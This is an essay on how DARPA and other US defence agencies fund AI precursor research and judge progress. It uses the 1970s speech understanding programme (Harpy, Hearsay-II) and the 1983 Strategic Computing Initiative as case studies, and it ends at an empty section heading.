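# How US defence research agencies fund the precursors of general intelligence and judge progress toward it

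## How US defence agencies fund AI research

US defence and intelligence agencies have funded artificial intelligence research since the early 1960s. They have mostly paid for components rather than attempts to build a complete general intelligence, such as programs that recognise speech, programs that learn from data, and chips with a layout loosely copied from brain tissue. Each component had a military or intelligence use. A precursor technology is one that an agency funds for its own uses but that could also become a component of general intelligence. The label is much easier to apply in hindsight, because an official who funds speech recognition cannot know whether a general system will one day need it in that form.

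General intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability of one system to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Other definitions are in use, and the choice affects when people expect AGI to arrive. Someone who requires only good results on written tests will expect it sooner than someone who requires a machine that could do any office job.

### The agencies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has played the largest part in this history. President Eisenhower created it in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It is part of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). DARPA pays universities, companies and government laboratories, which it calls performers, to do research, and runs no laboratories itself. It puts its enacted budget for fiscal year 2026 at $4.322 billion, up from $2.92 billion in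 fiscal 2015, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. Its staff is small for such sums. In 2016 DARPA counted about 220 government employees, and the nearly 100 programme managers among them oversaw some 250 programmes.

It is hard to say how much of this goes to AI. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the DARPA office that handles most computer science, guessed in a public conversation at a Washington think tank that around 70 per cent of the agency's programmes involved some AI, machine learning or autonomy (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). That figure includes programmes that only use AI, so one building a drone with a learned vision system would count the same as one studying learning itself. In May 2026 DARPA (2026) renamed Turek's office the Information Processing Techniques Office, an older name under which the agency had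 funded much of the early work on computing.

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does for the intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the military, and also runs programmes that last a few years. The government keeps IARPA's budget secret. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research belong to the individual services and fund university science largely through grants. They can renew these grants, so a laboratory may study one subject for one sponsor for a long time without facing a final test. DARPA sets an end date for each programme at the start, and its *Our Research* gives the average length as three to five years.

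Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, repeat an account that traces American peer review of research proposals to the naval office in the 1940s. In that account, a grants manager who felt unqualified to judge a proposal would post it to a colleague and telephone him afterwards for his opinion. Most public science funders turned this second opinion into a panel whose scores decide which proposals are funded, while DARPA continued to leave the decision to its managers.

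### From an idea to a solicitation

*Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) describes from the manager's side how a programme comes about, and AI programmes go through the same steps. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University, worked at DARPA from 2011 to 2014. There she conceived HACMS, a programme of four and a half years and $80 million to build software that attackers could not break into. It focused on formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should, which many people at the time thought useful only for toy problems.

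DARPA funding starts with hiring a manager, because the agency takes on a person and an idea together. At a DARPA meeting for prospective performers, an official explained that candidates write a sample pitch of one or two short paragraphs, then revise it in response to criticism so that the office can see how they handle it. They then meet current managers, the office's leaders and finally the agency's director. The pitch must give some reason to think the problem can be solved. The official said the transporter from Star Trek would not qualify, because anyone can state the aim and describe how people travel today, but nobody has a reason to think it could work. A former manager who writes in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* got the job three weeks after meeting the director.

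The new manager then has to turn the pitch into a programme, and the usual discipline is a set of eight questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. In substance, DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* runs:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice run out?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
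4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

Fisher adds a question to the list, asking why DARPA in particular should fund the work. The manager spends months talking to people in different fields to answer the questions, then has thirty minutes to present the case to the Tech Council, a body of office heads and agency leaders, and another thirty to take questions. Soon afterwards, the manager is told either to go ahead or to start again.

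If the council agrees, the manager writes a solicitation (which DARPA calls a Broad Agency Announcement), a public document that states the programme's aim and invites proposals. Fisher warns that the programme will fail if researchers do not understand what the manager wants. The manager holds a public day for questions, and a committee of government experts then helps judge the proposals against criteria set out in the solicitation. Fisher found this quite different from reviewing for the National Science Foundation, because she would depend on the winners.

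Offices also keep a general solicitation open for ideas outside any existing programme. The current one for computing, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), invites work on far more energy-efficient AI, AI that soldiers can understand and trust, and the risk that machines act against human interests. It does not list general intelligence among its goals, and it excludes research that would mainly make small improvements to the state of the art. Applicants send an abstract first, and only those DARPA invites may send a full proposal.

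### Phases, exams and endings

Heilmeier's eighth question, which asks how success will be checked, applies again after funding begins. A programme usually runs in phases separated by go/no-go milestones, which are tests that the manager sets in advance and that a project must pass to receive money for the next phase. DARPA has said that its programmes are heavily milestone-driven because some revolutionary goals will prove out of reach. When that happens, managers redirect or end the work. The practice of holding AI projects to agreed numerical targets goes back to the speech understanding programme of 1971.

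A good target makes it clear afterwards whether a programme succeeded. Goldstein and Kearney describe an example from outside defence, the 2010 battery programme of ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency modelled on DARPA. Lithium-ion systems for electric cars then typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. The programme gave ten teams a total of $35 million to aim for $250 or less, with more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre. In the final test of HACMS, in 2017, a professional team of hackers had full control of one section of a Boeing helicopter's mission computer. They tried to break out of that section and disrupt the aircraft while it was flying with two test pilots on board, and failed. The test was hard and the result was clear, though it shows only that this software withstood those attackers, not that it is "hack-proof".

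DARPA programme managers stay closely involved in the research between evaluations. Joshua Elliott, who managed AI programmes at the agency from 2017 to 2023, describes this routine in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. His programme ASIST tried to build software that could follow the dynamics of a small human team well enough to coach it. He divided the work into three parts. One covered the software agents, another covered psychology and social science, and in the third a single team built the virtual test bed and ran everyone's evaluations. Up to 200 people met every six months, working groups held calls five times a week, and managers spent whole days at a funded team's site reviewing the details.

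More recently, DARPA's leaders have wanted to start programmes smaller. At a DARPA meeting in late 2023, an official explained the "minimum viable program", in which the agency identifies the core hypothesis, builds the smallest programme that could confirm or refute it, and spends more only if the hypothesis holds up. One reason was that AI changes so quickly that a plan of several years may be out of date before it ends.

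When a DARPA programme succeeds, someone else has to take over the result: a military service, another part of the Department of Defense, or a company that sells the product back to the government. Turek gives the example of a programme on detecting manipulated images and video, whose algorithms DARPA passed to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. A newer body, the Transition Council, can approve extra money for work that has already succeeded technically but needs help to spread. Otherwise the programme ends, and DARPA moves the money elsewhere. The staff also move on, and DARPA warns readers of its archive of past programmes that they may be unavailable to answer questions.

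### Short terms and wide discretion

Program managers also leave after a few years. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* describes a two-year appointment that may be extended to four. Fisher put the maximum at six years, about as long as Elliott served, and DARPA's *Program Managers* gives the typical term as less than five years. At the hiring discussion, the official said that the computing office replaced about a quarter of its people every year.

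The reasons managers give for their limited terms are mostly about incentives. They say that people work faster when they see an expiry date on their badge, and that nobody stays long enough to build up personal power. DARPA added in 2004 that new managers are willing to redirect and even undo their predecessors' work. Fisher thinks that after some years a manager has no surprising ideas left to offer the agency.

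In exchange, programme managers get broad discretion. Elliott says that once leadership has approved a programme, its manager has a budget and a mandate, needs sign-off on the choice of performers, and otherwise faces a review about once a year. According to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a Congressional Research Service summary, DARPA's willingness to take risks and tolerate failure has led experts and some members of Congress, among others, to see it as a model for innovation inside and outside the federal government.

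Short terms do have a cost for anybody who wants long-range judgement. A manager who must go within four or six years gains little from being right about what AI will do in twenty, and will not be in the building to hear that the forecast was wrong. (Neither Fisher nor Elliott makes this point. It follows from the terms they describe.)

Elliott, drawing on a colleague's distinction, says a manager can fail in two ways. One is a failure of knowledge, which leads the manager to ask the wrong question or ask it at the wrong time. The other is misjudging what the technology will be able to do, and Elliott says he made this mistake himself. Over four years he spent perhaps $10 to $12 million on older language-processing methods to extract claims about cause and effect from text for analysts. When large language models arrived, he replaced the specialised components with a fine-tuned language model,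 which on the first attempt worked as well and in some cases much better. He thinks his premise was sound when he pitched it, but he had not foreseen how fast the rest of the field would move. He also says he ran too many programmes at once and learned late how much of the job is managing people.

Elliott says that if no programmes fail, the agency is taking too little risk, and that some high fraction ought to fail. Elliott also says that very few fail completely, because even those that miss their goal tend to advance a field in some way. These claims are in tension, though both may be true. If a programme that missed its target can still count as a success on other grounds, the number of successes is weak evidence of the quality of the original funding decisions.

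### What studies of the model have found

Outsiders have studied DARPA mostly through interviews and case histories, and mostly to see how managers steer work already under way. Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University, who published a well-known study of the agency in 2010, sorts funders by who has the ideas and who controls their execution. In a talk (Fuchs 2019, *ARPA*), she contrasted DARPA, which has a mission and empowered staff, with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which leaves far more to the investigator. This classification is useful for comparing funders, but it does not show whether the empowered staff choose well.

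Goldstein and Kearney studied that question quantitatively at ARPA-E. The agency asks outside experts to score nearly every full proposal, but a programme director can then pick any of them, and the agency's head almost always agrees. This makes it possible to compare the projects the agency chose with those it would have chosen by score alone. Goldstein and Kearney collected full proposals submitted up to the end of 2015. Reviewers had rated most of them from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and Goldstein and Kearney combined the ratings using the weights ARPA-E had published for each competition. They also interviewed several programme directors.

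Directors had "promoted" about half of the funded projects, meaning they chose them despite low scores. They tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer championed them. Proposals were also more likely to be selected if reviewers' comments included words such as "creative". On average, the promoted projects did as well as the rest on short-term measures.

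This is the best quantitative evidence here for letting one person choose projects, but it is weaker than it first appears. Publications, patents and early signs of market interest are poor indicators of whether a technology will be transformative ten years later, and producing such technologies is the stated purpose of these agencies. The comparison covers only funded projects, and nobody can observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over would have performed with funding. Equal performance on these measures means that discretion did no visible harm but also brought no visible benefit. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney discloses that he works for an investor in some companies that ARPA-E has funded.

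In 2017 the National Academies also assessed ARPA-E and judged its directors' independence essential to the agency's success. Goldstein and Kearney's analysis began as consulting work for that assessment, so the two are not separate findings.

The law that set up ARPA-E, as the National Academies point out, requires directors to recommend ending projects that fall short. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) treat the ability of staff to abandon, shrink or expand a project after it has begun as a set of options that most public funders lack. How to count the results is disputed. When a study in Nature Energy looked at start-ups that ARPA-E had backed, a spokesperson objected, in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, that it had left out start-ups that grew from university research funded by the agency.

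The usual argument for DARPA itself is a list of successes, drawn up after the fact. The agency names precision weapons, stealth, the internet, GPS receivers, voice recognition and early investment in mRNA vaccines, and says its results speak for themselves. It runs about 250 programmes at once, each lasting three to five years, so roughly 50 to 80 must end every year, or well over a thousand in twenty years. A handful of famous successes among that many could come from brilliant selection, or from fairly ordinary selection and a great deal of money. Fisher's account of HACMS has the same limitation on a smaller scale, since Fisher conceived the programme and it went well.

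Defenders can reply that a high hit rate was never the goal, and that one success like the internet justifies many failures. That is reasonable, but a list of successes can't show whether a different funder with the same money would also have produced the internet. A better test would start with all the programmes from a given period and the targets their managers wrote down at the time, and follow every programme to its end.

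### Three kinds of judgement

DARPA and IARPA judge AI constantly, but they judge different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A *target judgement* is a decision about whether a project did what its manager asked. The helicopter test led to one. A *readiness judgement* is a decision about whether a field deserves money now. The Tech Council makes this decision, and Heilmeier's third question is meant to address it. DARPA funded HACMS because it judged formal methods ready when the common opinion was that they were not. An *arrival judgement* is an estimate of when a capability will arrive, or of the probability that it will arrive by some date. Examples are estimates for speech recognition as good as a typist's by a given year, or for AGI by 2040.

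The funding process routinely produces target judgements and readiness judgements, because nobody can start or continue a programme without them. It rarely produces arrival judgements. Heilmeier's seventh question is only about how long the project will take, and the person answering it is trying to win a budget. No step in the process requires anybody to say when the wider capability will exist, let alone general intelligence.

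Officials have discussed this only informally. At the late-2023 meeting, one of them called the claim that AGI was only a little way off "a bit more optimistic than reality". A colleague later credited the answer to "Kathleen", so the speaker was evidently Fisher, who had returned to help lead the office. She thought that some very hard problems would remain however large the models grew, but she gave no date for AGI and did not define it. Turek said in March 2024 that he did not know the limits of current methods, doubted that they were guaranteed to reach human-level intelligence, and had never in his career been less certain about the right technical approach. At the meeting about hiring, officials listed questions about AGI for managers whom the office had yet to find, including how to defend against it and whether the existential risk was real.

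Fisher's office did regularly forecast what companies would build next, and how soon, to avoid funding the same work. If industry overtook a programme, the office would stop it. So a cancellation does not by itself show that officials thought a capability was far away. Elliott gave up his older language methods because something better had come sooner than he expected, but to an outsider that can look as if he had lost faith in the goal.

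## The speech understanding programme of 1971–1976

DARPA's first large AI grants came with few conditions, and researchers did not have to say what a program should be able to do by a given date. The agency's computing office opened in 1962 and for several years gave its AI money mainly to MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, gives the example of Project MAC at MIT, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified AI as a route to better military command systems, but he defined it broadly enough that researchers could work on theorem proving or robot vision without worrying about an application.

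Lawrence Roberts, who took over the office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which meant defending it to the Department of Defense and Congress. Also in 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function. Accounts differ on how much this changed. The National Research Council describes researchers who felt constrained by demands for interim reports and tangible results, although funding for the three main universities hardly fell. In recollections quoted by Nilsson (2009) in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, Roberts says the amendment brought paperwork and forced him to include more development work, but he did not think it had made him drop a project. Cordell Green, who defended the AI budget under Roberts, did not find the job very hard, since any large organisation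 that processes information can use computer science.

An essay from the Good Science Project describes the years under George Heilmeier, who wrote the eight questions, as the first prominent period in which the agency interpreted "useful to the military" narrowly. One later essay is weak evidence about a directorship, but the dates are clear. Roberts started the speech programme four years before Heilmeier took charge, so the agency had written targets for AI before Heilmeier.

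### Bargaining over the targets

Roberts wanted a machine that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against the project, but Roberts went ahead, with a panel of his own that included Licklider and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research.

Bill Woods, who worked on the programme at the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), described the bargaining four years later at a meeting recorded in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). By his account, the original request also included noisy input, replies in real time and a three-year deadline. After a couple of days, the experts answered that this was impossible, but that there was a good chance of success with five years and reasonable objectives.

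The targets they settled on appear in full in a 1980 paper by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*:

- **Speech:** connected, with no need to pause between words.
- **Speakers:** many cooperative speakers of General American, with slight tuning of the system for each.
- **Setting:** a quiet room and a good microphone.
- **Vocabulary:** 1,000 words, which the designers could select to a slight degree.
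- **Grammar and subject:** a "highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task.
- **Interaction:** "graceful".
- **Error:** less than 10 per cent semantic error.
- **Speed:** a few times real time on a computer executing 100 million instructions per second.
- **Date:** demonstrable in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success".

The final item is a rare arrival judgement, though it was conditional on DARPA paying for the work.

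Semantic error was a lenient measure. An answer counted as correct if the system sent the database the same query that a perfect transcript would have produced, even if the system got a word wrong. In late 1976 Hearsay-II, one of Carnegie Mellon's two entries, got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of its sentences but got the meaning wrong in only 9 per cent.

Woods also described experiments that help explain why an artificial grammar seemed a reasonable concession. They showed that the sound alone did not contain enough information and that knowledge of the language had to supply the rest. People tried to read speech from spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time. When they looked at short stretches without context, they made errors on about 25 per cent of the sounds, even though they could name several candidates. When they could search a vocabulary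 for matching words and judge what would be meaningful, they identified 96 per cent of the words.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow it with another five-year project. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, BBN, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

### How Harpy searched for a sentence

Harpy, Carnegie Mellon's other entry, grew out of a comparison between two of the university's earlier systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Dragon represented every permitted sentence as a path through a single network and compared the recording with all the paths. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes how Harpy kept the network, removed the probabilities Dragon attached to each step, and followed only a few of the best paths.

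A toy grammar from the project shows what the network contained. A sentence is either "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The grammar permits only six sentences from its seven-word vocabulary, and the listener never has to choose between more than two words. Without a grammar, the same seven words could form 2,401 four-word strings.

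Harpy's compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, then replaced each word with a small graph of its pronunciations. It also applied rules for how sounds change where words meet. For the 1,011-word test language, which people used to search a collection of documents, the resulting network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

At recognition time, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and moved through them from left to right. If *m* is how well node *j* matches segment *i*, the score of the best path reaching that node is

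S(*i*, *j*) = *m*(*i*, *j*) + the best S(*i* − 1, *k*) among the nodes *k* that lead to *j*.

After each segment, Harpy discarded every node whose score fell too far below the best score, a method called beam search. This automatically kept more nodes where many paths looked equally good and fewer where one was clearly ahead, so the system typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes.

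Hearsay-II instead used separate programs to handle syllables, words and grammar. Each program posted guesses to a shared store called a blackboard, where the others could extend or reject them. Hearsay-II's designers expected this design to work better for kinds of knowledge that would not fit into one fixed network.

### The scores, and whether they met the target

Wayne Lea, who had worked on the programme at Sperry Univac, published a comparison in 1979 that Erman and colleagues reproduce. The branching factor is roughly the number of words the grammar allows at each point. The final column gives millions of computer instructions per second of speech, and the target works out to about 300.

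| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 1,011 | 33 / 46 | 9% / 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 men | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 man | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Hearsay-II has two entries because Carnegie Mellon tested it with two grammars. SRI's system is missing because SRI had run it only with a simulated front end in place of real word recognition.

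In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy called the result one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He had led the Carnegie Mellon work, so he was not a neutral judge. According to the National Research Council, some researchers, including research managers at DARPA, believed the programme had missed its objectives. The disagreement was partly about how the groups had run their tests, the details of which nobody had settled at the start.

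The grammar also made the task easier. Without it, a recogniser with a 1,011-word vocabulary would have to choose among all 1,011 words each time somebody spoke one. Harpy's grammar had a branching factor of 33, meaning that it allowed about 33 words at each point in a sentence. This made the choice about thirty times smaller and reduced the information the recogniser had to find from about 10 bits per word to 5. For a seven-word sentence, the average length in Hearsay-II's tests, it left roughly 4 × 10^10 candidates instead of 10^21. HWIM had a branching factor of 196, so it faced about six times as many words as Harpy at each point, and the two systems' error rates are not directly comparable.

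Hearsay-II's developers tested the effect directly by varying the vocabulary and the grammar over 34 sentences. With 250 words and their tightest grammar, semantic error was 5.9 per cent. Expanding the vocabulary to 1,011 words under the same type of grammar raised it to 11.8 per cent. Keeping the 250 words but loosening the grammar raised it to 20.6 per cent. So a small vocabulary with a freer grammar was harder than one four times as large with a strict grammar. (These percentages correspond to two, four and seven wrong sentences, so the direction is more reliable than the exact sizes.)

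The branching factor is a rough measure. For what appears to be the same document-search task, Erman and colleagues elsewhere give an average of 10 permitted words under the grammar and 40 in the test sentences. The branching factor also does not reliably predict error, since HWIM made fewer errors than SDC's system even though HWIM's language had nearly twice the branching.

Even so, Harpy met the requirements of the 1971 document, which set no limit on how artificial the grammar could be. Its semantic error was 5 per cent, half the permitted 10 per cent, and it used about a tenth of the permitted computing. It made about nine mistakes in 184 sentences, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 9 per cent, still under the limit. Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, which gives an interval of about 3 to 28 per cent, so that test could not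 show whether it had passed.

The objection to the grammar is therefore an objection to the target, because the panel fixed the size of the vocabulary, which is easy to count, but not how far the grammar could restrict it, which turned out to matter at least as much. The panel never defined "graceful" interaction, and Lea's comparison gives no score for it. In practice, "many speakers" meant five, each of whom supplied about 20 training sentences. In a separate test on strings of digits, Harpy's word error rate was 2 per cent, but it rose to 7 per cent when Reddy's group used one set of sound templates for 20 speakers, and up to 11 per cent over the telephone.

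### Why the money stopped

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund Roberts's second five years. The termination was not a verdict on the September tests, because Major Carlstrom of DARPA's computing office had told the contractors at the November 1975 workshop that the programme would end in another year. He said that speech recognition had reached a milestone, with demonstrations now possible that had not been realistic before, but that funding was very strained and would probably be hard to keep at the same level. He invited the Army, the Navy, the National Security Agency and others partly to find out what they might pay for.

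So the official responsible thought the research was going well and expected the money to shrink anyway. The poor impression that the tests made on some managers can't have helped, and Heilmeier's narrower idea of usefulness may have counted against another five years, but neither explains a warning given ten months before the tests. (The minutes also don't fit a popular story in which DARPA, feeling deceived, cancelled Carnegie Mellon's speech contract in 1974. Reddy was still presenting the work as part of the programme in late 1975.)

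Later events suggest that a useful product was not close when the programme stopped. James Baker, who built Dragon, and Janet Baker left Carnegie Mellon in 1975 for IBM, where their 1,000-word system needed about an hour to decode a sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. In 1997, 26 years after Roberts had asked for a 10,000-word vocabulary, the company released a program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research Council traces that product directly to the work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975, so it would be wrong to take the programme's end as a sign that the research had led nowhere. Dragon's statistical technique, hidden Markov models, was the one that lasted. It treats speech as the observable output of a chain of hidden states and calculates the most probable chain.

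### Common tests, every year

DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, as part of the Strategic Computing programme. This time managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance. The National Bureau of Standards, later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, worked with DARPA to run evaluations every year on common tasks and test material. In this kind of evaluation, each group develops its system on shared recordings and then transcribes new ones that it has not seen. The usual score is the word error rate:

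word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

This removed much of what people had argued about in 1976. No group could choose an easier grammar than its rivals, or test on 22 sentences from one man while another used 184 from five people. AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI also took part, though they were not DARPA contractors. According to the National Research Council, every participant soon adopted whichever techniques had scored best, and these techniques moved quickly into products. The Council adds that the yearly contest may have narrowed the range of approaches, and that critics saw the contest as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research.

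*Performance vs. Perplexity*, a summary from 2000 or later, lists word error rates on the tasks used in this period. Perplexity refines the branching factor by accounting for how likely each word is. A perplexity of 60 means that predicting the next word is as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management (naval database queries) | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
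| Air travel enquiries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

These numbers compare results across tasks, not years, so they do not separate the progress due to the yearly tests from that due to faster computers or more data. They do show that vocabularies of 20,000 words or more had become feasible, though with error rates that Roberts's panel would have thought too high. Harpy's word error in 1976 was 3 per cent, against 4 per cent for Resource Management, but Harpy's task was easier because the system was tuned to five speakers and used a stricter grammar.

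Repeated tests on one fixed task are good at showing whether this year's systems beat last year's and which group's method works best, but they are much less informative about any other task. In *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, the same acoustic component ran with several different language models, and errors rose steadily with uncertainty about the next word, even for careful speech in good recording conditions. Other factors also affect difficulty, since conversation has a lower perplexity (a measure of that uncertainty) than newspaper text but twice the error rate.

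A falling error rate is even weaker evidence about general intelligence. The evaluation fixes the input as a recording and the output as a string of words, and a system can improve by exploiting regularities that exist only in that task. By 1980 researchers had applied Hearsay-II's blackboard design to protein crystallography, images and data from multiple sensors, but the 1976 tests did not measure this adaptability. Tuning did improve test results, and Harpy had received far more of it than Hearsay-II, whose team assembled its final configuration only in August, a month before the programme ended. Even with its error cut from 5 per cent to zero, Harpy could not have recognised a sentence outside its grammar, because its network had no path for one.

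## The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

In October 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Over the next ten years it spent about $1 billion on the initiative, on top of its existing computing budget. DARPA had pursued a single capability in its speech programme of the 1970s, but it now tried to advance computer chips, computer designs and AI software together, on a timetable that linked them.

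The main account of the initiative is *Strategic Computing*, by the historians Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned the book, spent months disputing who would control its findings, and withdrew funding before it was finished. The historians never got all the files they requested, but former employees gave them many documents from attics and basements.

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), arranges the work in layers. The bottom layer is shared infrastructure, such as networks and research computers. The next layers are chips and then computer architectures, many of which would use large numbers of processors at once. These would run software for vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the oil pressure is falling, check the pump".

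The software would in turn support three military applications:

- The Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself on missions such as reconnaissance.
- The Pilot's Associate would take over routine work in a fighter cockpit and advise the pilot.
- The battle-management system would help the commander of a naval carrier group to predict enemy action and choose a response.

The Strategic Computing Initiative was the closest DARPA had come to a programme for general intelligence, but none of its applications needed a machine that could do most of what people can do. DARPA compared the land vehicle's planned vision and motor control with those of "lower animals".

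### Kahn's research programme and Cooper's applications

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed the programme. He thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university groups with more people and ideas than they could use. In his first draft, in September 1982, he requested $648 million to $730 million over six years. Most of the AI money would go to "generic applications", software for tasks such as speech or planning that could be adapted to many uses. He expected only one or two specific military applications to make much progress in that time.

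Robert Cooper, the agency's director, supported the programme but did not think he could sell it in that form. He had previously run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and he wanted to know what a commander in the field would get and when. Without an answer, he could not explain to Congress why the programme needed $600 million rather than $700 million, or show halfway through that the work was on track.

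According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn objected to naming and dating applications in advance, though not to applications themselves. He liked to compare research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West. If the explorers could have described beforehand what they would find, they would not have needed to go. On this view, a research plan has to change as results come in, whereas the Apollo programme could set its milestones at the start because it was mostly engineering.

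Cooper's answer changed what the researchers had to do, so I don't think it's enough to say that the two men were answering different questions.

Congress needs dates to compare programmes, and even a guess can serve that purpose. But once a date is in a plan, contractors have to work towards it. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper seemed to understand how uncertain the work was but thought a larger computing budget required this kind of pitch.

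The pitch also drew on competition from Japan, which in autumn 1981 had unveiled its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build fast computers for AI. Kahn's 1982 draft gave this competition as the reason for spending so much. Some researchers were alarmed, including Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's computer science laboratory. Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project posed no major threat, but he found it useful for getting money from Congress. By May 1983, Kahn's next draft had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival.

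Cooper still found that draft too abstract. While Kahn was in hospital that September, Cooper assigned the rewrite to Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist who had joined the agency a month earlier, and she worked on it with a small team. Her version started with the applications, which would set the requirements for the software. The software would then set the requirements for the computers, and the computers would set those for the chips.

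The early budget looks more like Kahn's programme than Cooper's. For fiscal years 1984 to 1986 DARPA planned to spend $295 million, of which only $48 million, or 16 per cent, was for military applications. The technology base would get 54 per cent and infrastructure 27 per cent. (Spending on applications was due to rise later in the decade.)

### How research questions acquired dates

Cooper also wanted timelines, which Conway lacked the expertise to supply. Kahn agreed to provide them if the document carried no author's name. He asked specialists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with suitable funding, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. DARPA staff then fitted the answers together.

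These forecasts of when capabilities would arrive came from people who stood to receive the money. Allen Newell, who had helped to set the speech targets in 1971, later said of the computing office, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves." The forecasts may still have been honest, but nobody involved had much reason to give a late date.

The results included:

- **Land vehicle:** travel up to 50 km across country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Its navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and would apply 7,000 of them per second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second.
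- **Battle management:** about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second, with another billion per second for understanding English.
- **Vision:** recognise simple terrain and crude objects in 1986, match landmarks to a map in 1988, handle obstacles in complex terrain in 1990, and carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene in 1992.
- **Speech:** recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1988, adapting to each speaker, and from a 10,000-word vocabulary in 1992, whoever was speaking.
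- **Signal processing:** a billion operations per second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade.

To schedule its vision research, DARPA estimated how much computing power vision would need, starting from a university robot that could steer itself down a corridor with obstacles in it. The robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. A person walks a metre in about 0.7 seconds, so the program would have to run roughly 1,300 times faster to keep up, which agrees with DARPA's figure of three orders of magnitude. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the program would have to run 15,000 times faster, before allowing for scenes more complicated than a corridor.

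This arithmetic is sound only if the program already works and is merely slow. If a program cannot tell a shadow from a ditch, a faster computer will not correct the mistake. DARPA saw that existing programs worked only in narrow settings, and it planned research on recognising objects in shadow, from different angles and when partly hidden. But nobody could calculate how long that research would take, whereas engineers had some basis for predicting computer speeds.

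Even the computing estimates were loose. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, but later in the same chapter it put the long-term requirement for vision at a trillion. It described the trillion as a millionfold improvement on machines that ran at just under 100 million operations per second, although a trillion is only about ten thousand times that speed.

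Kahn's first draft had also ranked AI technologies by how ready they were, with work on the most ready to begin first. Image understanding was in the last of his three groups, along with planning aids and methods for getting knowledge out of experts and into programs. A year later, the final plan made vision, which the land vehicle depended on, one of the four areas to start immediately. The need for a good demonstration is a likely reason for the change, although better research results may also have contributed.

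The plan also did not resolve how contractors were to start designing the applications before the technology they were supposed to use existed. Roland and Shiman point out that contractors could be certain of getting the new components on time only if the research was not very adventurous. Without that certainty, they would have to use what they could already buy.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

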